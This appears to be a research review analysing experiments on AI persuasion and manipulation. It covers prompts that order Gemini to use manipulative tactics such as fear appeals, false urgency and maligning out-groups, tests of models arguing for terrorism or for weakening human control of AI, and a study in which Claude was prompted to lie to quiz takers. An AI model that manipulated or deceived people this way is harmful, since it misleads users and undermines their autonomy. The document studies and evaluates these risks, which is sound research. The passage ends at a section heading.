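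The nine studies had 10,101 participants and covered policy, finance and health in each of three countries, the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the policy studies, participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they compared two fictitious supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and the other less likely to cause side effects.

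About a third of participants read information cards favouring one option. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which was given one of two system prompts. Both gave it the covert goal of promoting one option, but only the manipulation prompt told it to use specific manipulative tactics. The milder prompt told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

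Akbulut and colleagues measured belief in two ways. A belief that started neutral or on the promoted side counted as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. A belief that started on the other side counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint. Participants could then act on their views, in some cases by giving up or risking bonus money. The last column of the table gives the adjusted p-value for the difference between the two prompts.

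| Outcome | Cards | Milder prompt | Manipulation prompt | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 0.79 |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 0.40 |
| Policy: would sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 0.55 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.00 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 0.016 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 0.44 |
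| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 0.83 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 0.32 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.025 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.0001 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 0.99 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 0.72 |

In the policy studies, a model judge checked every reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming or maligning an out-group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies under the manipulation prompt and 8.8% under the milder one. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the prompts. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that more frequent manipulation is not necessarily more successful.

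The policy results support this conclusion only weakly. The share of beliefs that flipped was about 3.5 percentage points higher with the manipulation prompt than with the milder one. The 95% interval calculated from the counts is roughly −3 to +10 points, so the tactics could still have a sizeable benefit. The prompts also differed in only about one reply in five, which would shrink the measured effect of any tactic that worked.

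Some tactics may also have offset others. Belief change was less common in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more common where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. But Akbulut and colleagues did not randomly assign individual tactics, so these links may not be causal.

The rates of 30.3% and 8.8% depend on the judge, which was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. When experts labelled a small number of the difficult replies, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 means chance, and their agreement with laypeople was −0.05. An agreement of 0.15 is very low, though Akbulut and colleagues count it in the judge's favour because the judge matched the experts more closely than laypeople did. The judge found tactics in only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model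 only had to help someone decide, which is better evidence that it is reliable. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 8.8%, unless the judge tends to mistake honest but one-sided argument for manipulation.

### Why the prompts differed in finance and health

Outside the policy studies, the manipulation prompt strengthened more beliefs than the milder prompt in finance (49% against 42%) and health (59% against 50%), and it flipped more beliefs in health (55% against 41%). None of the actions differed significantly between the two prompts. The judge examined only the policy conversations, so nobody knows how often the model used manipulative tactics in finance and health, or whether those tactics caused the gains.

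Only the manipulation prompt told the model to manipulate, and only the milder prompt forbade misinformation and deception, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two instructions. In health, the ban may explain much of the difference. The supplements did not exist, so the model had few true facts to offer beyond the short descriptions in the study. Under the ban it would have to repeat those facts, whereas without it the model could invent clinical details. Participants' ratings of the model's knowledge are consistent with this explanation. In health, the average was 2.8 out of 5 under the milder prompt and 3.3 under the manipulation prompt, whereas in the policy studies both averages were 4.3 or 4.4. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics also made it keep closely to the information it had.

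Akbulut and colleagues use the 8.8% as a measure of the model's more intrinsic tendency to manipulate, but the model might have manipulated more if its prompt had given it a covert goal without banning deception. Separating the effects of the order to manipulate and the ban on deception would take four prompts, one with both instructions, one with neither, and two with only one of them.

The comparison with the cards depends on how persuasive the cards were. In health, the cards were reviews by users of the supplements, and they strengthened significantly more beliefs than Gemini did under the milder prompt. The cards promoted the same option as the conversation, so this result doesn't mean that the conversation pushed people away from that option.

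Akbulut and colleagues also report large differences between countries, with participants in India differing significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons combined all three conditions, including the cards, so the differences could reflect how readily people in India sign petitions or spend a bonus. Showing that manipulation works differently in India would require comparing the effect of the prompts in each country.

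### Tests that score only the attempt

Researchers can measure whether a model tries to persuade someone to join a terrorist group, even though they can't ethically test on people how well it would succeed. The Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Kowal and colleagues introduced in 2025, instructs a model to persuade someone of one of 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and extreme crimes. GPT-4o plays a person who rejects the statement, and judges classify each of the model's replies as an attempt, a refusal, or neither.

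All the models that Kowal and colleagues compared in 2025 argued for the harmless statements every time. On the most harmful topics, the models varied widely in how often they attempted persuasion, and many would promote acts that they refused to help with directly. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 such topics but refused all 100 requests for help with the acts themselves.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reports the newest results, which cover more recent models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no persuasion attempts on the most harmful topics. They also refused 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on weakening human control of AI, where earlier models from the same companies had almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted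 persuasion on about 35% of the most harmful topics. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash made markedly fewer attempts than Gemini 3 Pro.

These rates depend on the prompt's wording and on how much the model is set to reason before it replies. The original prompt described the exercise as a research study and told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate on the most harmful topics was 75%. The reasoning setting mattered more. The rate was about 90% at the low setting and 25% at the high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting. A claim that Gemini 3 Pro will promote terrorism is therefore incomplete without the prompt and the reasoning setting. All of these prompts tell the model to persuade, so the test measures whether it obeys a harmful instruction, not whether it would start persuading on its own.

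A test without real people can't show whether anyone would change their mind, or even keep reading. It may also give a wrong picture of how the model would behave with real people, because their messages influence its replies. In the Google DeepMind study, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies to simulated participants under the manipulation prompt and 22.3% under the milder one, both more than twice the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants converse. Some of the gap may come from the instructions, since the researchers could prompt the model more aggressively when no person would read the replies.

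Small tests with people can also leave the question open. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a greater propensity to manipulate than earlier models but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing a participant's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the error bars were so wide that the increase was not statistically significant. They think the newer model is probably more effective as well as more prone to manipulate. That is a fair reading of the best estimate, but the error bars are also compatible with no improvement.

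## The same prompts given to different models

Giving the same prompts to several models can show whether an instruction works equally well on all of them. Refusals can distort this comparison by making a model seem less able to persuade than it is, but they played almost no part in the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, which included seven commercial models and 19,145 participants.

### Seven models, two issues and two prompts

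The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants and used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The models argued either for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants or against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The second, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which argued against the participant's existing view. Both experiments randomly assigned the issue, the model and either the plain prompt or the information prompt. Most of the comparison group watched an unrelated video.

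Chen and colleagues report 100% compliance in the first experiment and a single failure in the second, when Claude discussed both sides instead of arguing for one. The 100% figure can't come from reading GPT-4.1's transcripts, because a technical fault prevented the researchers from recording them. They did record GPT-5's transcripts, so refusals can't explain its results.

Averaged over both prompts, Claude was the most persuasive model in each experiment. In the second experiment, it raised support for the side it argued by 18.7 percentage points, ahead of GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). Chen and colleagues describe this ranking as stable across issues and sides.

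### The comparison with campaign advertisements

In the first experiment, some participants watched a 43-second campaign advertisement for in-state tuition. The advertisement raised support by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, using the older Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

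The minimum wage advertisement failed to load, so the participants assigned to it saw a blank page and became part of the comparison group. Chen and colleagues instead compared the chatbots with their earlier experiment, where a similar advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points. Reweighting that sample to resemble the new one lowered the figure to 5.9. The chatbots' average effect of 13.6 points is larger than both estimates.

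There is therefore good evidence that these chatbots persuade better than an advertisement, but it comes from only one advertisement per issue. Exposure was also unequal, since a conversation could last more than eight minutes and typically included about 600 words from the chatbot. The size of the advantage also depends on the prompt. With the information prompt, GPT-4.1 moved opinion on tuition by 16.0 points, only 2.5 more than the advertisement, and that difference could be due to chance.

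### How the prompt changed the ranking

The information prompt came first among eight prompts in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues copied it word for word. Averaged over all their models, it did no better than the plain prompt. The average hides a large difference between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second experiment. Each cell in the table is a persuasive effect in percentage points:

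| | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Prompt contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Model contrast (Claude − GPT-5) | −3.0 | +9.3 | Interaction: +12.3 |

The information prompt nearly halved GPT-5's effect and slightly raised Claude's. GPT-5 led by 3.0 points under the plain prompt, but Claude led by 9.3 under the information prompt. Gemini 3 fell from 15.9 to 13.6 and Grok 4 rose from 10.4 to 13.7, so GPT-5 went from first of the four models to last. Its second place in the overall ranking averages these two positions.

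The appendix compares every combination of model and prompt with the group that had no conversation. It contains no direct test of a prompt contrast or of the interaction. The published standard errors are 4.0 and 2.9 points for GPT-5 and 5.4 and 5.2 for Claude. If the four estimates were independent, the standard error of the interaction would be the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(4.0² + 2.9² + 5.4² + 5.2²) ≈ 9.0

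An interaction of 12.3 points would then be well within the range of chance. But this calculation is too pessimistic. Chen and colleagues averaged each figure over two issues and two sides, and their standard errors include the variation among those four cases. Much of that variation affects both models and both prompts alike, so it cancels when one subtracts within each case:

| Issue and side argued | GPT-5, plain → information | Claude, plain → information | Interaction |
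|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition, for | 25.9 → 19.1 | 32.7 → 31.1 | +5.2 |
| Tuition, against | 10.1 → 7.5 | 8.1 → 6.8 | +1.3 |
| Minimum wage, for | 28.4 → 6.4 | 16.1 → 25.0 | +30.9 |
| Minimum wage, against | 18.1 → 9.9 | 12.7 → 18.8 | +14.3 |

The interaction has the same sign in all four cases, and its simple average is 12.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 calculated from the published standard errors for each case. The published errors may be too small, because splitting a model's participants by prompt should raise them by up to 40%, as it did in the first experiment, but they barely changed in the second. If they were all 40% larger, the standard error of the average would be about 4.0, and the average interaction would still be more than three times that.

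With the same correction, GPT-5's loss from the information prompt (9.9 points, standard error 2.7) and Claude's lead under that prompt (9.7 points, standard error 2.8) are also secure. Claude's average gain from the prompt is uncertain (3.0 points, standard error 2.9) and comes entirely from the minimum wage. GPT-5's lead under the plain prompt is just as uncertain when measured by the share of supporters. On the original five-point scale, that lead is 0.18 (standard error 0.08), which is better evidence that the ranking reverses. The choice of scale also changes the result for Gemini 3, because the information prompt raised its effect on the five-point scale but lowered its effect on the share of supporters.

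The first experiment supports the finding about OpenAI's models, because a different OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, also did worse with the information prompt in a separate sample. It fell from 17.1 points with the plain prompt to 12.7, a drop of 4.4 with a standard error of about 1.6. The other three models gained between 0.7 and 1.8 points, but none of these gains is distinguishable from zero.

### What the two prompts changed besides facts

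GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 became more persuasive with the information prompt in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so being an OpenAI model doesn't explain GPT-5's drop. In those experiments, the plain and information prompts opened with the same paragraph. In Chen and colleagues' study, only the plain prompt asked for concise replies, and only the information prompt gave the model the role of a canvasser and told it to hide its aim. The different effects on GPT-5 and Claude therefore can't be attributed to the demand for facts alone. GPT-5 may have responded badly to that demand, or it may have benefited more than Claude from the request to be brief.

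Both models followed the instruction to supply evidence. Another model rated the conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. For use of named sources and numbers, GPT-5's rating rose from 1.8 under the plain prompt to 4.8 under the information prompt, and Claude's rose from 2.3 to 4.6. But GPT-5 also asked participants much less about their own situation. Its rating for such questions fell from 4.0 to 2.8, while Claude's fell only from 3.8 to 3.5. GPT-5 may have started lecturing participants instead of conversing with them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by telling GPT-5 to supply facts and keep asking questions.

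### Why the credit has no single division

Suppose a campaign switches from GPT-5 with the information prompt to Claude with the plain prompt. Its persuasive effect rises from 11.0 to 17.4 points, a gain of 6.4. It seems natural to ask how much of the gain comes from the better model and how much from the better instruction. The answer depends on which change one counts first:

| Order of changes | Credited to the model | Credited to the prompt | Total |
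|---|---|---|---|
| Model, then prompt | +9.3 | −2.9 | +6.4 |
| Prompt, then model | −3.0 | +9.4 | +6.4 |

If the model change is counted first, the new model accounts for all the improvement and the new prompt does some harm. Counting the prompt change first reverses these roles. Both calculations use the same four numbers, so adding participants would make the estimates more precise but would not show which order is right. The two orders would agree if the interaction were zero, but it is 12.3 points, so the credit given to each change shifts by 12.3 points when the order changes.

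One way to divide the gain between the model and the prompt is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each change's contribution over the possible orders of making the changes. Here it gives each about 3.2 points. But switching the model helps a great deal under one prompt and seems to hurt under the other, which the even split doesn't show. Someone deciding whether to switch models needs to know the difference between the models under the prompt they will use.

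Replacing GPT-5 with Claude while keeping the information prompt has a definite effect of +9.3 points, but there is no definite answer to how much of a result is due to the model in general if no prompt is specified.

### Averaging over a stated set of prompts

A researcher might reply that the prompt need not be a single text. One can state a set of prompts, average each model's effect over the set and compare the averages. If the information prompt has weight w and the plain prompt has weight 1 − w, Claude's lead over GPT-5 is:

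(1 − w)(−3.0) + w(9.3) = −3.0 + 12.3w

With equal weights, Claude leads GPT-5 by 3.15 points, close to the gap between the two models in Chen and colleagues' overall ranking. The lead falls to zero when w, the weight on the information prompt, is about 0.24. Claude is therefore more persuasive if at least a quarter of the prompts resemble the information prompt, and otherwise GPT-5 is.

This answer is useful to someone who knows the mix of prompts. For example, a company that runs its chatbot with a fixed collection of prompts can weight them by how often it uses each one. The answer is much less useful for a general claim about which model persuades better, because nobody knows what mix of prompts campaigns or propagandists write, and two prompts that researchers happened to choose are not a sample of that mix.

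The choice of prompts can matter greatly even when the set is large. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examined a ranking of chat models based on people's preferences between replies. Adding questions from one category, up to about 10% of the total, moved some models up by as many as 15 places. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when the added questions were in Hungarian. These were users' questions, not system prompts, but with any average, whoever chooses the set influences which model wins. Fixing the set in advance prevents deliberate selection, though it doesn't make the set representative.

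### Persuasive capacity as a maximum

For some purposes, such as assessing the risk of misuse, the best measure is a model's persuasive capacity, meaning its effect under the best available prompt, rather than its average effect across prompts. A determined propagandist has to be assumed to look for the prompt that works best. Measuring this capacity requires specifying which prompts are allowed, because a model can be more persuasive with a prompt that includes a researched dossier and sample conversations than with one limited to a paragraph.

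No experiment tries every possible system prompt, so apart from chance error, its best result is only a lower bound on how persuasive a model can be. For GPT-5, the lower bound would have been 11.0 points with the information prompt alone. A second prompt raised it to 20.4, and a third might raise it further.

The better of the two prompts for each model gives 20.4 points for GPT-5, 20.3 for Claude, 15.9 for Gemini and 13.7 for Grok. This puts GPT-5 and Claude in a virtual tie, whereas Claude was ahead on the average. These figures are only lower bounds on how well each model can persuade on these two issues in this format. They can't establish which model has the greatest capacity, because an untried prompt might, for example, suit Grok much better.

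Chance error, by contrast, can make the estimate too high. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the best result will tend to pick a prompt whose measured effect was raised by luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analyses this problem, known as the winner's curse, in rankings of language models and estimates that halving the expected overstatement takes about four times as many test tasks. In a persuasion study, suppose several prompts are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The best of two would overstate the true effect by 1.1 points on average, and the best of eight by 2.8, so a "lower bound" chosen this way can exceed the true capacity.

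The remedy is to choose the best prompt with one group of participants and measure its effect in another. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar to estimate the effect of the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personal data and training, which was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. They predicted how persuasive each conversation would be from results that excluded it, selected the 500 with the highest predictions and measured how far opinion had moved in them. Because a conversation's own result did not affect whether it was selected, luck should not have inflated the estimates much.

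### What equal prompting effort requires

Giving every model the same prompt is fair in one sense, but the prompt may suit some models better than others. On tasks with right answers, this can change how models rank. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) compared rankings based on default prompts with rankings based on prompts tuned for each model. The average rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), using the best of several prompts for each model raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the models' order on five of seven tests. Tuning also helps some models more than others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started behind two other models on chess puzzles and overtook both after automatic prompt tuning.

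Tuning the prompt for only one model is even worse. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) gave one model at a time its best prompt and left the others with their defaults, and this changed the rankings. The paper tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, but a company could do the same to make its own chatbot look persuasive or a rival's look dangerous.

Equal effort means putting the same amount of work into each model's prompt, even if the final prompts differ. The researcher should set that amount in advance, as a number of candidate prompts, hours of a writer's time or participants for testing, and then compare the models, each with its chosen prompt, on new participants. This estimates how persuasive each model is after a given amount of prompt development. The estimate is a lower bound on the model's capacity, but it can be compared across models. Equal hours still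 don't guarantee equal skill, since a writer may be more familiar with one model than another.

Testing several prompts on each of several models is expensive when the test subjects are people. Chen and colleagues had about 620 participants for each combination of model and prompt in their second experiment. At that size, testing ten prompts on each of four models would take nearly 25,000 people, not counting any new participants needed to retest the best prompts.

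### A field trial of two sales agents

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 commercial websites between May and September 2026. Software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to a site with no AI agent, one with an agent called Javo, or one with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Some visitors to 20 of the sites could chat with human staff. Javo is a version of the open model Qwen3-32B with further training on 4.6 million commercial conversations, including training that favoured replies followed by progress towards a sale. The GPT-5.2 agent relied on instructions alone to persuade visitors.

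In the table, "conversion" is the share of visitors who bought, booked or became a qualified lead. "Chatters" are visitors who sent at least one message.

| Javo compared with | Outcome | Relative change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1 to +14.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Conversion among chatters | +21.6% | +16.9 to +26.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2 to +22.6 |
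| Human staff | Conversion among chatters | +0.5% | −5.0 to +6.0 |

Comparing only the visitors who chatted is reasonable for the two AI agents, because both opened with the same greeting and visitors sent their first message before either model had written anything. Almost the same proportion of visitors sent a message to each agent (8.07% and 8.06%).

Javo and GPT-5.2 had different prompts, although Tannenbaum attributes Javo's advantage to the model on the grounds that the two agents had the same interface, tools and prompt. Both received the same instructions for each site, but GPT-5.2 also got a block of sales advice to find out what the customer needs, answer objections with facts from the catalogue and propose a next step. A sales trainer had 14 hours to write it, the same time that went into tuning Javo's prompt. The trial therefore compares two combinations of model and prompt. Under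 an identical prompt, Javo's advantage would have been larger if the extra advice helped GPT-5.2, and smaller if it hurt, as the information prompt hurt GPT-5.

Matching hours equalizes effort better than using identical text, but not fully. The instructions that both agents shared had presumably been tuned for Javo rather than GPT-5.2, and Tannenbaum doesn't say whether the trainer tested alternative versions. GPT-5.2 also seems to have followed the advice only partly, since it asked about needs before its first recommendation in 61% of conversations, compared with 82% for Javo.

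Two of the results are hard to reconcile with the rest. If Javo earned 10.0% more than no agent and 16.9% more than GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.2 earned about 6% less than no agent (1.100 / 1.169 = 0.94). Tannenbaum doesn't comment on this. The calculation is approximate because the figures are averages over sites, but a loss of that size would suggest that something was wrong with the GPT-5.2 agent, possibly its prompt.

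The revenue gain over GPT-5.2 is also surprisingly large. Visitors who never wrote to the agent saw the same thing in both groups, so the whole gain must come from the 8% who did. With orders of equal size, a 21.6% rise in these visitors' conversion could raise total revenue by 16.9% only if they accounted for 78% of revenue, but Tannenbaum's planning assumptions imply that they would make about 29% of purchases. Much larger orders from Javo's customers could explain the difference, but the paper gives no results for order size.

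Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of AISO Boost, the company that operates Javo, and many of the websites came from Tannenbaum's network of clients and agencies. This commercial interest gives the author a reason to prefer a weak competitor, and the competitor's strength depended partly on a prompt the author commissioned, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

Separating the effect of the training from that of the instructions would require testing at least two more agents in the field, GPT-5.2 without the sales advice and Qwen3-32B without the training. Tannenbaum tested the untrained Qwen3-32B on simulated customers, where it scored 5.73 out of 10, compared with 7.01 for Javo and 6.21 for the best general-purpose model. This suggests that the training helped, but simulated customers are a poor substitute for real ones. Tannenbaum notes that models' scores on the same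 sales test correlated at only 0.24 between two different simulators.

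## The same task given to people, and the same chatbot under another label

In the trial of sales agents, human staff on some of the websites did about as well as the trained agent with visitors who wrote to them. A control group that had no persuasive conversation can't show this. If a model moves opinion by 10 points relative to that group, the model could be a skilled persuader, or the task could be so easy that anyone with ten minutes and a willing listener would do as well. To make a claim about the model's own ability, researchers therefore need to compare it with another persuader given the same task.

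A human persuader h can follow a written brief q in place of a system prompt. The experiment then estimates Y(m, p) − Y(h, q), which isolates the difference between the persuaders only if p and q ask for the same thing and both sides have the same facts, time and listeners. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher raised it by 0.35. But the teacher couldn't answer objections, so we can't infer who would have done better in a conversation.

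### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to giving people and AI the same task. Its four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who talked to either an AI or one of 295 human persuaders. The human persuaders were ordinary Prolific users, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten positions on British policy and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The comparison group talked to an AI about something non-political.

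In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points, and the debaters moved it 6.0 points less. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved opinion 5.9 points less than the AI did (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5). The experts were about half as persuasive as the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that individual persuaders of the same kind differed little and that none exceeded the AI's average, so choosing the best experts would not have helped much.

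The people and the AI models had the same goal but different instructions. In these three experiments, all the models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, received an information prompt, the strategy that had ranked first among eight in the 2025 study. The people seem to have been free to argue as they liked. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts.

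The human persuaders also had advantages that no prompt gives a model. The experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. Each debater had about five practice conversations. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and knew the issues a week in advance. But the chat software stopped them from pasting text, to keep out AI-written answers, and from typing while they waited for a reply. Without these restrictions, someone with a file of prepared answers would normally be faster.

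The AI's tested strategy probably explains some of its lead but not all of it. In the 2025 study, the information prompt was about 2.3 points more persuasive than the plain prompt. Subtracting that from the AI's 6.0-point lead over the debaters leaves 3.7 points, though this is only a rough estimate because the information prompt's effect varies so much between models. The human conversations that relied more on stories, values or open questions were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so this doesn't show whether the AI's instructions would have helped them. Finding out would require an experiment that gave some of them those instructions.

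### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI in two ways. They gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They also tested an AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. The last column of the table shows how far each persuader fell short of the unrestricted AI in the same experiment.

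| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before reply | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters (first experiment) | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI with human limits | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The coached debaters tied with the restricted AI but still lost to the unrestricted one. Their shortfall was 1.9 points smaller than in the first experiment. It is unclear whether the coaching caused this, because the second experiment had no uncoached debaters.

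The researchers imposed the two limits in different ways. Software set the speed by drawing a delay for each reply, with a target of 92 seconds. The prompt set the length, but the models followed it only loosely, and some wrote too much while others wrote too little. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day. If s is the share of the planned conversations already complete and M is the model's average length so far, the next target was:

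Target = (51 − s × M) / (1 − s)

For example, if a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, its new target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. This brings the overall average close to the debaters' average, but individual messages could still be much longer or shorter.

The limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. They also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims persuaded more. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and people. They conclude that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver.

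Random assignment shows that the two limits together reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, but they changed length, speed and the number of claims at the same time. Testing one AI that sends long messages slowly and another that sends short ones immediately would help show which limit mattered. The restricted AI also kept a strategy that calls for many facts, which is hard to carry out in 50 words. A prompt written for short messages might have put it ahead of the coached debaters, so their tie with this prompt doesn't show how persuasive the models can be under human limits.

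Whether speed counts as part of a model's ability depends on the question. Anyone who deploys the model gets its speed along with its arguments, so the full advantage is the relevant figure for a campaign or a regulator. The restricted comparison is more relevant to whether the AI argues better than an expert, message for message, and in that comparison the AI had no advantage over the coached debaters.

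### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to share concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

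Compared with a group that had talked about something else, participants gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is well established. The paper's claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The comparison also favoured the AI in some ways. The researchers picked the model that had done best in their earlier experiments and a strategy that had worked in earlier research, while the canvassers, who presumably work mostly by speaking, had to type.

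In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their policy opinions five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 to divide, and those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

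### A quiz with paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz, which can show whether a persuader leaves people better or worse informed. The experiments on policy opinions can't show this, because those opinions have no correct answers. Of the 1,242 Americans who took part, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 answered ten two-option questions. Some quiz takers worked alone, and the others chatted about each question with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

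The human persuaders and Claude both had the correct answer, except on questions about future events, where they had a recent trend instead. Claude's system prompt described the exercise as a game the partner had consented to. It allowed the model to lie, forbade it from ever revealing its side, and asked for concise, casual writing with occasional typos. The human persuaders earned £5, and the 50 most successful got another £10.

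| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid people |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz taker followed a persuader arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Quiz taker followed a persuader arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Change in accuracy, persuader argues for the right answer | +12.2 | +7.8 |
| Change in accuracy, persuader argues for the wrong answer | −15.1 | −7.8 |

The change in accuracy is a better measure of persuasion than how often quiz takers followed the persuader, because many who followed a truthful persuader would have chosen the right answer anyway. The change is given in percentage points, relative to people who worked alone and got 70.2% right. By this measure, Claude raised accuracy more than the paid people did when arguing for the truth, and lowered it about twice as much when arguing against it.

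The human benchmark was much weaker here than in the contest with debaters. Each human persuader had about a one in seven chance of a £10 bonus, and they wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. The result shows that Claude could out-persuade people who had a modest incentive, but not that it could out-persuade people who were trying hard.

In a follow-up with 559 new participants, Liu and colleagues replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3 and compared it with the human persuaders from the original experiment. On the types of question that both experiments used, quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and people 59.3% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). Claude's overall rate on these questions was 67.2%, significantly higher than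 DeepSeek's. But the researchers recruited the two samples separately, so the comparisons with DeepSeek are weaker than the one between Claude and people.

Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. Its success rate was about 13 points above the human rate on the first question and fell by about 1 point per question, which would leave a lead of roughly 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost all of that lead. The human persuaders' success rate stayed level. For both models, the decline was clear only when they argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of a model's false arguments also followed that model less often afterwards. This suggests that people learned to distrust the models, but it doesn't explain why they didn't learn to distrust dishonest humans too.

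Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded partly by sounding certain, because it used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and persuaders who used them were more successful. Two results count against this as a general explanation. DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but persuaded less. In the contest with the debaters, the AI used fewer such words than people did and still won.

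### The same chatbot presented as a person or as an AI

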